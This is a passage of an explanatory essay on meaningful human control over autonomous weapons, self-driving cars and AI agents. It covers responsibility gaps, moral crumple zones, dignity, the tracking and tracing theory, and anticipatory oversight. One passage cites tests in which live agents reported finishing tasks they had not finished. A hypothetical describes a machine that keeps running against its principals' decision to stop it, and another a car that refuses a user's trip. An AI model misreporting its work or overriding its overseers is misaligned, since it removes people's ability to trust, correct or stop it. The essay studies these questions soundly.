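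The last step is Sparrow's moral principle that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe even our enemies that much respect. By this principle, using the weapon is wrong if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. An army could still declare the officer responsible, but that would be unjust to her.

### Commanders and the risks they accept

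Most critics attack the claim that the commander lacks control. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks a conscientious commander will deploy an autonomous weapon only where it can reliably recognize when killing is permissible, and that a commander who deploys it elsewhere is responsible for what happens. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher they discuss, holds that a person controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a valley may not control which truck it hits, but she controls whether the people in the valley face the risk of a strike, and she can answer for imposing that risk.

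Matthias had anticipated a similar argument and rejected it. He wrote that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. This seems too hasty, at least for war, because commanders almost never have guarantees and people still often blame them for taking bad risks.

The better answer, from Amoroso and Tamburrini, is that a commander can claim control in Himmelreich's sense only if she is confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she had in mind when she gave the order. In a crowded city, or when her weapon meets the enemy's autonomous weapons, she may have no basis for that confidence. If something bizarre then happens, she can plausibly say that she could not have foreseen it.

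This excuse is morally weak because a commander who knows that she can't predict a weapon can decline to use it, and launching it anyway looks reckless. But the excuse may still succeed in criminal law. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that convicting someone of an international crime requires proof of a mental element, which they describe as intent or knowledge. Their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, also included recklessness. If recklessness is enough, a court could convict many of the commanders who risk using an unpredictable weapon, and the gap shrinks. If it isn't, a commander could be clearly to blame for a massacre without being guilty of a war crime.

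The argument also applies to fewer weapons than its popularity suggests. Sparrow himself thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Matthias's reasoning applies to machines that change their behaviour as they learn, which a munition with a fixed target profile does not do. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version, in which the machine stays the same but its surroundings change, is the relevant one for most weapons that armies have used. A commander can often reduce this risk, for example by shortening the search.

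The philosopher Robillard goes further than these qualifications. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), he contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

### Could we live with a gap?

Other critics accept that there may be responsibility gaps but doubt that they matter so much. Matthias's example of a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio gives them some support. A sandstorm blocks the view, signals take twenty minutes to arrive from Earth, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. If we can accept this for a Mars rover, perhaps we can accept it for a weapon that causes fewer deaths than the alternatives.

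Sparrow allowed that war includes accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objected to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue instead that the crucial moral question about killer robots is whether they redistribute the risks of war fairly, not whether someone is responsible. They argue that respect for persons does not require an individual to be responsible for each person killed in war.

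Amoroso and Tamburrini think the gap would remain even if a state promised to compensate every civilian victim of its autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. Compensation repairs a loss but does not include a criminal trial's declaration that someone did wrong. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal's remark that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

Both sides seem to be right about different kinds of case. If a well-tested weapon kills a farmer in a freak accident, compensation and an honest explanation may be all that anyone owes his family, as with a freak accident involving a shell. But an army that regularly uses weapons nobody understands, and pays for the damage afterwards, is still failing in its duty of care. The responsibility argument therefore supports requiring that someone be able to understand the weapon and limit its use, but it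 gives much less support to requiring that someone approve each attack.

### Blaming the nearest human

If we close the gap by putting a human in the process, that person may be blamed for a failure he had little power to prevent. The C-RAM operator has only half a second to use his veto, but investigators would easily find his name after an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a position like his. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term has caught on among people who work on human control. When researchers in Delft and elsewhere completed a handbook on the subject in 2023, the university in Delft titled its announcement *Ensuring that humans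 don't become a machine's moral crumple zone*.

Sparrow saw that it is unjust to blame an officer for what she could not control. The crumple zone raises the practical worry that a rule requiring human control could routinely produce this injustice. Davidovic notes that if the aim is only to assign responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment of control might be enough, as long as it is clear. An army that wanted only someone to hold responsible could then settle for nominal control. Answerability is therefore a reason for meaningful control only if it is fair, meaning that the person who takes the blame had the knowledge, time and power to act differently.

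Giving a person the last word may not achieve what human control is meant to secure. Sparrow described fighter pilots who rely on software to turn radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the icon is wrong, it is hard to say how much of the decision was hers. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people tend to trust machines too much, and that this bias gets worse when their only job is to override a decision the machine has already made.

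Commanders can also escape blame. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders under pressure to act faster than their adversaries will let machines become a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. An organisation could easily have both problems at once, with senior officers blaming the system and investigators blaming the sergeant at the console, and adding another human operator would fix neither.

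### Dignity

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit a civilian and someone was always accountable for what they did, because they think a machine should not decide that a human being will die. According to Horowitz and Scharre, Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, bases the need for human control on rights to human dignity that he finds in the Geneva Conventions and elsewhere. They also cite Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on extrajudicial killings, among those who think that humans should make such decisions no matter how well machines could make them.

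The argument has to explain what a person killed by a machine has been denied, since he would also be dead if a soldier had shot him. Sparrow's answer, which builds on the work of Thomas Nagel, is that even in war we have to relate to our enemies as persons, and a decision to kill someone has to be compatible with that relationship. When a machine decides, there is no such relationship, because in an important sense nobody has decided whether this person should live or die. Amoroso and Tamburrini base their moral agency role on this idea.

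Burri is unconvinced, arguing that neither a lion that hunts its prey nor a robot that attacks a combatant because of its programming is being inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate, and ignores the moral weight of choosing to take or spare a life. The analogy also has a simpler problem, because nobody sends the lion to hunt. If someone released lions into an enemy camp, we could sensibly ask whether that person had treated the people there with respect.

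This suggests that the main question is who does the killing. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the strongest version of the argument works only if we think of the robot as the killer. If the robot is merely the means by which a commander kills, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as it does with many other signs of respect. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that the contrast with weapons people already accept is "illusory". An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the individuals it kills, and neither does a pilot who bombs a barracks at night.

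The critics are right that much accepted killing in war is impersonal. Defenders can answer that this shows how badly we already treat our enemies, or that the gun crew at least decided to shell those people in that place. The second answer is more useful for understanding control because it bases respect on a human choice about particular people. But by that standard, a commander can also show respect when she launches a weapon, as long as she knows well enough whom it will kill.

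Better sensors and longer trials will not persuade someone who thinks that being killed by a machine's decision is degrading in itself. Yet a conscript might reasonably prefer to face a machine that would accept his surrender rather than a frightened nineteen-year-old who might not. The safer option for him would then be the less dignified one.

### One munition, judged three ways

An example with made-up numbers helps to test premise 3. A commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile radar, which has a crew of four and is somewhere in a square ten kilometres across. She has a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it detects a matching radar signal and then dives onto the source. Israel's Harpy NG, which Amoroso and Tamburrini use as a test case, works like this and can search for up to nine hours without human intervention.

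Suppose that no civilians are near the radar at launch, and that in each half hour there is a 3% chance that the crew will drive it beside a school or a clinic and stay there. After *n* half hours, the chance that the radar is near civilians is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 3% after half an hour, 11.5% after two hours and 42% after nine. These are worst-case figures, because the munition may well find its target before the time runs out. Suppose also that the commander's legal adviser considers anything above 5% too risky for this target, although the law of war contains no such figure. Without further checks, the search would have to end after about fifty minutes.

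The commander considers three arrangements. In the first, the munition searches for two hours with no link to anyone. In the second, it searches for half an hour, again with no link. In the third, it searches for two hours, but before it dives, an operator sees a picture of the target and has twenty seconds to approve or refuse. The operator notices nearby civilians nine times out of ten, which cuts the risk from 11.5% to about 1.1%.

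| Arrangement | Worst-case risk to civilians | Within the 5% limit? | Someone fairly answerable? | A human decides on this crew's deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, no link | 11.5% | No | Yes, if the commander knew the risk | Not just before the strike |
| Half an hour, no link | 3% | Yes | Yes, if the commander knew the risk | Not just before the strike |
| Two hours, operator approves | 1.1% | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if he really considers them |

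For lawful conduct, the length of the search and the quality of the operator's check matter here, and a shorter search and a good operator can substitute for each other. If the operator is tired and identifies civilians only half the time, the risk rises to 5.7%, and the half-hour search with no human check is safer. This fits Davidovic's view that if safety is the aim, only evidence about what works should decide where to place the human.

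The length of the search hardly affects whether the commander is answerable. If she orders the two-hour search knowing the 11.5% risk, she is clearly answerable for a reckless order. If nobody told her the risk, she may have an excuse even after a half-hour search. The operator improves safety the most but makes blame harder to assign. If he misses a child in a grainy picture, he could take the blame for the commander's decision to allow two hours.

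The minutes and the percentages don't determine whether an arrangement respects dignity. On the strict reading, a human must make the final decision, so both arrangements without a link would fail even if the risk to civilians were zero. Amoroso and Tamburrini are slightly more permissive. They think that limits on area and time, or "boxed autonomy", are usually insufficient, unless they are so tight that the choice of target is reliably traceable to a human. That depends on how many radars are in the square. If there is only one, the commander has arguably decided to kill its crew. If there are five, she has decided that one of the crews will die, and the munition's sensors select which.

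Premise 3 therefore looks sound, at least for this weapon. Lawfulness depends on the time limit and the error rate, answerability depends on what the commander knew and how jobs were assigned, and dignity depends on whether a human chose these particular people. These are different kinds of control, so we can't simply rank them on a single scale.

### One package for every purpose

Many people in the debate write as if a single form of human control serves every purpose. For example, in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic expect a single requirement to protect dignity, help armies comply with the law and promote accountability. Horowitz and Scharre also offer one set of components, centred on informed decisions, for all three of their concerns.

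In the radar case, such a package exists. The commander could limit the search to half an hour, record that she knew the risk, and have a well-trained operator approve the strike. The risk would fall to 0.3%, responsibility would be clear, and a human would consider the crew. So the reply is correct for some weapons, and for those weapons negotiators can ignore the problem of ranking.

Sometimes every option open to an army sacrifices something that someone wanted human control to secure. Suppose the radar crew know about loitering munitions and so never transmit for more than fifteen seconds at a time, and the munition can find them only while they are transmitting. An operator who takes twenty seconds to decide will never approve a strike in time. The army can remove him, which abandons the strict dignity requirement. It can give him five seconds, which makes him little better than the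 person who presses a button when a light comes on. Or it can let the radar go on guiding missiles at aircraft that are evacuating wounded people.

A package can also seem to serve every purpose because it adopts an undemanding version of one of them. Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot has meaningful control when she fires at an aircraft she cannot see, with seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on. This much control may be enough for legal and moral responsibility, but those who think respect requires attention to the person being killed would want more.

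### Letting the strictest purpose decide

Another reply is to set the threshold by the most demanding purpose, on the view that satisfying that purpose would also satisfy the others. Amoroso and Tamburrini come close to this. They insist that people must fill all three roles "jointly and invariably", and they would require high levels of human control for every weapon by default, with exceptions only where states have agreed on them. They favor caution because nobody can predict well enough how these weapons will behave, and the possible mistakes are grave.

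Following the strictest purpose is an attractive policy under uncertainty, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the human. But premise 4 still applies. The purposes can be ranked by strictness only if they lie on one scale, and in the radar example they did not. An operator who approves every strike satisfies the strict view of dignity without ensuring that anyone is fairly answerable. And when waiting for human approval leads to deaths, as with the radar that transmits for fifteen seconds, following the strictest purpose means ranking dignity above the lives of the people the delay endangers, which may be right but needs a defence.

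Such a defence would have to persuade people who disagree about what belongs on the list as well as its order. Simpson and Müller doubt that individual responsibility for every death belongs on it, and Burri doubts that a robot's attack shows any disrespect. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still treats responsibility, dignity and compliance with the law as separate concerns behind the demand. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept lighter supervision for systems that shoot down rockets, where no human is the target and waiting for approval could be fatal. Most people would agree with that exception, and it suggests that even supporters of the strictest standard weigh the purposes against each other when the stakes are high enough.

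## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The most developed philosophical theory of meaningful human control builds on earlier accounts of the control a person needs to be responsible for her own actions. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended one of these accounts to actions that people carry out through machines. On their theory, a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the right human reasons and at least one human properly understands it. Neither condition requires a person to monitor the system while it acts.

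### Guidance control

The theory they extended was published in 1998 by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who distinguished two kinds of control. A standard example of the difference is a learner in a car with dual controls who turns right to splash a pedestrian. Her instructor also wanted to go right and would have forced the car that way if she had tried to go straight on, so she could not have made it go another way. But the instructor never touched the controls, and the learner steered for her own reason, so we can blame her for the splash. Fischer and Ravizza say she had "guidance control" and that this is enough for responsibility. Matthias, by contrast, counted having alternatives among the conditions for control.

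Guidance control has two conditions. The first is that the "mechanism", the process that actually produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation, must be moderately responsive to reasons. To test this, we keep the mechanism the same, imagine that the reasons were different, and ask what the person would then have done.

"Moderately" excludes two extremes. If responsibility required people to respond to every good reason, no one would be responsible for acting against their better judgment. If responding to any reason at all were enough, a delusional man would be responsible for what he did merely because one bizarre consideration would have stopped him. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a person to recognize reasons, some of them moral, in a regular and intelligible pattern, but it is enough that she would sometimes act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarize the condition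 somewhat more strictly, requiring her to be able to recognize reasons and act on them in "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". They give the example of an agoraphobic man who sees that someone in the street needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but he is excused because his phobia makes it extremely difficult.

The second condition is that the mechanism must be the person's own. She must believe, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she can't blame it for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well but still fail this condition, because the reasons are another person's.

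### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the mechanism through which a person acts can also include instruments, software and other people. When a commander attacks with a weapon, the weapon is part of the mechanism, and we can ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza asked about a mind.

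Some philosophers think responsibility depends on a power, found only in humans, to act outside ordinary chains of cause and effect. If they are right, it is hard to see how anyone could stay responsible for a decision after handing it to a machine. Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires no such power, so it allows that people might remain responsible for decisions they delegate.

Their first condition becomes *tracking*: the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper that derives four design properties from the theory, compares this to how the mercury in a thermometer follows room temperature.

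Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves the room while Federer is beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final, comes back to see him serving at match point, and switches off, convinced that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes, and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it. According to Nozick, a person *S* knows a proposition *P* only if:

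1. *P* is true.
2. *S* believes *P*.
3. If *P* were false, *S* would not believe it.
4. If *P* were true, *S* would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition, because he would have believed in Federer's victory even if Federer had lost.

An autonomous system has to satisfy conditionals of this kind twice over. Its picture of the world must follow the facts, so that it registers children near a target if they are there and does not register any if they aren't. Its behaviour must also follow the reasons of the relevant people. If *R* is a relevant reason for an action *A*, we can write this as a similar pair:

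- If *R* held, the system would do *A*.
- If *R* did not hold, the system would not do *A*.

A good test record does not establish either relation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The sensor-fused shell has a similar weakness, because a school bus could match its target profile. So the shell by itself does not track the commander's reason for attacking, which is that the target is a combat vehicle.

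But the commander is part of the system too. If she fires only over a small area that she has just checked, and would hold fire if a bus were there, the whole system may track her reason well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Separate lanes could bring such cars under control without changing their software. They also accept that many systems will only probably respond correctly, so someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability.

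### Tracing, and why nobody needs to be watching

The second condition, *tracing*, is a version of ownership. Philosophers already used the term "tracing" for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's earlier choice to everyone who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system. At least one of these people must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and that others may justifiably hold those effects against her.

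The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though the army appears to have both a competent design team and a responsible officer.

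Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Asaro, think that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because tracking concerns how a system would behave if the reasons were different, and a decision made long before the attack can secure that behavior. Tracing can also lead back to people who designed the system or planned its use. But the two philosophers doubt that existing military procedures guarantee enough understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before deploying such a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

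Under this theory, C-RAM is under meaningful human control if the gun reliably fires at incoming rockets and at nothing else, and the officer who deployed it understands how it can fail and accepts responsibility for it. Unexpectedly, the operator with half a second to use his veto contributes almost nothing to that control. If the gun could not distinguish helicopters from rockets, adding a second operator with another half second to veto would not help.

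The theory does not answer the objection from dignity, since it shows at most that delegation is compatible with responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robotic weapons of 2018 could not, in unstructured surroundings, track what the law of war requires, but they left open whether a highly autonomous weapon might one day be under meaningful human control.

### Four situations on the road

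Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose. For a car there are many candidates. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, notes that responsibility and control could be spread among the government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, sorts the reasons themselves into moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering).

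An invented case, based on an example in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, shows how much depends on which reasons are selected. A self-driving car is taking a woman home in time for a football match. She is happy to go slightly over the speed limit and to ignore a stop sign that other drivers often ignore. An official at the traffic authority wants cars to follow the rules as written.

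| Situation | Occupant's reasons favour | Official's reasons favour | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road | Braking | Braking | Brakes |
| The road is clear and the limit is 50 km/h | Driving at 57 | Driving at 50 | Drives at 50 |
| There is a stop sign at an empty junction | Rolling through | Stopping | Stops |
| A branch blocks the lane beside a solid centre line, and nothing is coming | Crossing the line | Waiting | Waits |

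If only the official's reasons are relevant, the car matches them in all four situations and seems to pass. If only the occupant's are relevant, it matches them in one situation out of four and fails. If both are relevant, no car could match them all, because they require incompatible actions in three of the situations, so someone would first have to rank them. Reprogramming the car to suit the occupant would reverse the first two verdicts. Data about the car cannot show which verdict is correct.

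A car's behavior matching someone's reasons in four situations is evidence of tracking but does not prove it. A car with an engine too weak to exceed 50 would also satisfy the official on a clear road, without responding to him. To test for tracking, we would have to ask whether the car would go faster if he raised the limit to 60.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a car should be able to comply with every traffic rule at all times and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but possibly not with one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. That is sensible for speed limits and stop signs, but less obviously right for the branch, where the car might wait for hours because of a rule meant to prevent head-on collisions. If the official's relevant reason is the rule's purpose rather than its wording, then his reasons favour crossing too, and the car's behaviour matches them in only three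 of the four situations. Whether three is enough depends on how much responsiveness is "sufficient", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect to vary with the context.

*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) recommends tracking as a foundation for guidelines on routine but ambiguous driving situations. Such guidelines could be useful, but their writers will have to choose between a rule's wording and its purpose, much like the judges in Hart and Fuller's debate over a rule banning vehicles from a park.

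### Near and distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci, working with Santoni de Sio, arranged the candidate reasons by how closely they bear on an action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that "proximal" reasons are close to the action in time and narrow in content, like the intention to brake now. "Distal" reasons are more remote and broader, such as a plan to get home safely, a professional commitment or a social norm.

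A car can respond perfectly to its driver's near reasons and still fail to respond to distant ones. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a white truck as sky. The car would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake, so in that narrow sense it was under his control. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond better to the driver's distant reasons.

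They also sketched a simple rule for handling conflicts between reasons, which Atay Kozlovski discusses in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The car should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. Suppose Lucy asks to drive manually, and the car lets her. Its sensors then detect an obstruction, and she isn't slowing down. Her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distant reason of safety, so the car takes back control.

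The rule works for Lucy because the more distant reason is also the more important one, but a more distant reason can be less important. Suppose a passenger on her way to a job interview feels ill and wants to stop at once. Her plan to attend the interview is more distant than her wish to stop, so the rule would keep the car moving. One could reply that her health is a still more distant reason and outranks the interview. That may well be right, but then the result depends on which distant reasons someone includes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that which reasons a given system should track "remains a normative question".

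Kozlovski points out that even a complete list may not favour a single action. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, even though the two are not exactly equal. An officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny has to weigh justice, deterrence and reconciliation, which a computer could not add up because they have no common unit.

When human reasons permit more than one action, a system could perhaps still track them if we accepted any permitted action. Answerability is harder to preserve. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons would also have permitted giving it to another. A doctor who follows the recommendation may be unable to tell the second patient's family why the first patient received the organ.

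### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which a person acts on, from normative reasons, which really count in favour of the action. A gunner who fires at an ambulance because he mistakes it for a troop carrier has a motivating reason to fire but no normative one.

In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that tracking has to concern normative reasons, and Baum and colleagues agree. He uses the example of a drug addict, who acts on motivating reasons, namely a craving and a belief about how to satisfy it. If the addict lacks control, it is because he can't respond to the good reasons he has to stop. Veluwenkamp concludes that Fischer and Ravizza's condition must be about normative reasons, and that the tracking theory should be too, since its plausibility derives from theirs.

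This seems right as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but it creates problems. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, and we probably don't want cars to do that. One proposal he discusses would restrict in advance which moral considerations a system takes into account, so that a car would stay off people's lawns but ignore the purpose of the trip.

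An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is more troubling for the normative reading. A commander launches an unlawful attack to gain an advantage, using a weapon she knows cannot comply with the law of war. They hold that the weapon satisfies both tracking and tracing, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad ones, and that she is clearly culpable. On the normative reading, the weapon would fail tracking, so it would be outside meaningful human control even though it did exactly what she intended.

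The choice between the readings may therefore depend on the purpose of control. If the aim is to find someone who can answer for harm, it makes sense to ask whether the weapon did what the commander wanted. To ensure lawful conduct, it makes more sense to ask whether the weapon responded to the considerations that should have stopped her.

Veluwenkamp also worried about how to identify who is in control. Some writers on the theory infer this from whose reasons a system tracks, which works only if reasons belong to particular people. A man may have a reason to visit a woman that a stranger lacks, because she is *his* mother. But a utilitarian, who thinks we should maximize happiness, would say that the reason is the happiness the visit brings, so anyone who could bring as much has an equally strong reason to visit. If all normative reasons are like that, the operator, the designer and the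 regulator have the same ones. A system that tracks the operator's reasons then also tracks everyone else's, so we can't tell from this which of them is in control.

Veluwenkamp identified three possible solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that normative reasons are shared in this way, return to motivating reasons, or assign responsibility through tracing instead of tracking. He preferred the last option, which also seems to require the least change to the theory, since tracing already requires a particular person. But tracking would then no longer tie a system to anyone in particular, so a system could satisfy it simply by doing what there is good reason to do. Kozlovski accordingly treats tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals and values.

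### A machine that is always right

A machine that responded perfectly to every moral reason would meet the tracking condition on the normative reading, even if nobody understood it or could stop it. Yet in that case no human would control it, just as people who benefit from a saint's good judgment do not control the saint.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that this machine fails the tracing condition, which is a good answer to the case as described. They write that systems which no human understands and endorses are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". They compare such systems to people under psychological manipulation, who respond to someone else's reasons but not to their own.

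Tracing works less well if we add an engineer who helped build the machine. She understands it thoroughly and knows that others may blame her for what it does, but she can't alter it or switch it off. She still meets the formal definition of tracing, which requires only understanding and an awareness of responsibility. Now suppose the people the machine serves decide, after long reflection, that they want it to stop, but they are mistaken. The machine carries on because it responds to the reasons that really hold. The engineer can explain why, but it would be strange to say that she or anyone else controls it.

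Elsewhere, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make tracing more demanding by requiring that someone involved always be both able and motivated to step in before harm occurs. The engineer does not meet this requirement, at least once the machine is running, so the objection fails. But the requirement brings back the power to change what happens, which Fischer and Ravizza had set aside. The learner in the dual-control car could do without that power because she was steering the car herself. When a machine steers, someone seems to need the power to redirect or stop it, or at least to refuse to start it.

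If the engineer could have refused to launch the machine, she can be held responsible for launching it, but that doesn't mean she controls it now. The theory asks only for as much control as responsibility requires. In this case, that may be too little for people who worry mainly about a machine they cannot stop.

### Setting the reasons in advance

Baum and colleagues developed the theory further in September 2026 for AI agents, systems that pursue goals through many steps with little supervision. Their main example is a secretary agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts replies, and arranges or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. The leader would gain little by delegating if she approved every action, but she would find some problems too late if she reviewed only overall patterns.

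Over a week, the agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a minor topic, yet turn away mostly students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader regards supervising students as one of her central commitments. The agent would then have responded to her near reasons every time, but not to a distant one.

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory" oversight as a complement to intervention. Before the agent starts, the principal (the person who delegates the work) sets out a "normative agenda" covering the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what to weigh when the rules don't settle what to do, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. This works only if she can express her reasons and their exceptions, compare the agent's record with them, and make changes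 that reliably take effect. Where current technology can't meet these requirements, Baum and colleagues think people should postpone high-risk deployments rather than relax the standard.

The requirement that changes take effect partly answers the worry about the machine that is always right. An agent tracks an agenda only if its behaviour would change if the agenda changed, so the principal keeps some power over the agent when she isn't watching. However, that power depends on how good her information is, and Baum and colleagues cite tests of live agents in which some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

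They also reply to Veluwenkamp that the reasons in the agenda come from the principal's roles. The research leader has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor these particular students as their supervisor. Everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but confidentiality is in this agenda because of her position, so a system that tracks the agenda tracks *her* reasons. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

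That limit should matter little in an army, which assigns roles carefully. But accepting the reply may mean conceding more to Veluwenkamp than it seems. We pick out the research leader because she holds the position and set the agenda, and we could establish both without checking whether the agent tracks anything. This is close to his own suggestion of leaving responsibility to tracing.

Baum and colleagues hold the principal answerable for harm even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable means that others can demand a justification from her, whether or not she is to blame. If the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, Baum and colleagues would ask whether her agenda was adequate to her role and whether her inspections were proportionate to the risks, not whether she foresaw that message. This narrows the responsibility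 gap, but partly by using a weaker standard of responsibility than Sparrow, who wanted someone whom it would be just to blame for a death.

### "Relevant", "sufficient" and "proper"

If the theory is right, an operator's distance from an attack and her time to react matter to control only if they affect whether the system responds to the right reasons. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on adds no responsiveness, and neither does an officer who cancels one strike in five at random. The theory also lets us test for control by changing a reason and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes, a test that the phrase "meaningful human control" did not provide by itself.

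Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that whether a system passes the test depends on which moral reasons are relevant, whose reasons they are, and how responsive the system must be. Two people can therefore accept tracking as a condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, as the occupant and the traffic official might.

Tracing requires a "proper" understanding of the system, but what counts as proper is also unsettled. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says that the theory is deliberately vague on this point so that it can suit different settings. The commander with the loitering munition may know that a two-hour search carries an 11.5% risk to civilians without knowing how its sensor classifies signals. That is probably enough to make her answerable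 for ordering the search, but she may need to know more to realize that the enemy has started using a different radar and that the figure no longer applies.

The theory replaces one evaluative term with several, but the new ones are easier to apply, especially where an institution has already made some of the choices they require. Traffic law gives the official's reasons priority over the occupant's in most situations, and licensing rules specify what a driver has to know. For weapons, some of the relevant reasons come from the law of war, since distinction, proportionality and precautions bind whoever plans or decides on an attack. Two governments that accepted tracking and tracing could still disagree about the loitering munition, but they could say whether they disagree about which reasons it has to respond to, how reliably it has to respond, or how much its commander has to understand.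 Trials of the munition would help with at least the last two.

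## Proposed definitions, tested on hard cases

Tracking and tracing help to analyse a case, but a weapons inspector or an engineer needs a list of requirements. Several writers have proposed lists since 2015 but have not agreed on one. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that interpretations of the phrase have diverged as people try to apply it.

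One way to test a list is to imagine two inspectors, one strict and one lenient, who disagree about how much human control is enough. A question on the list is checkable if both would still give the same answer. "Did a person activate the weapon?" is checkable, but "Did she have sufficient information?" is not, because the inspectors could agree about everything she knew and still disagree about whether it was sufficient.

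### What the user has to know

Article 36 listed four key elements of control in 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology and the context. A human should make a timely judgment, act on it, and be able to intervene in time afterwards. The fourth element is accountability "to a certain standard", which should extend beyond the commander to the people who produce the technology and supply the information.

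Inspectors could check much of this, including which objects match the weapon's target profile, whether its warhead scatters fragments, and whether anyone told the commander these facts. They could also compare two uses of the same weapon. Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change. (A large patch of open sea may still be easier to know than a small piece of land.) So the list can show that one attack is under more control than another, but not that either is under enough.

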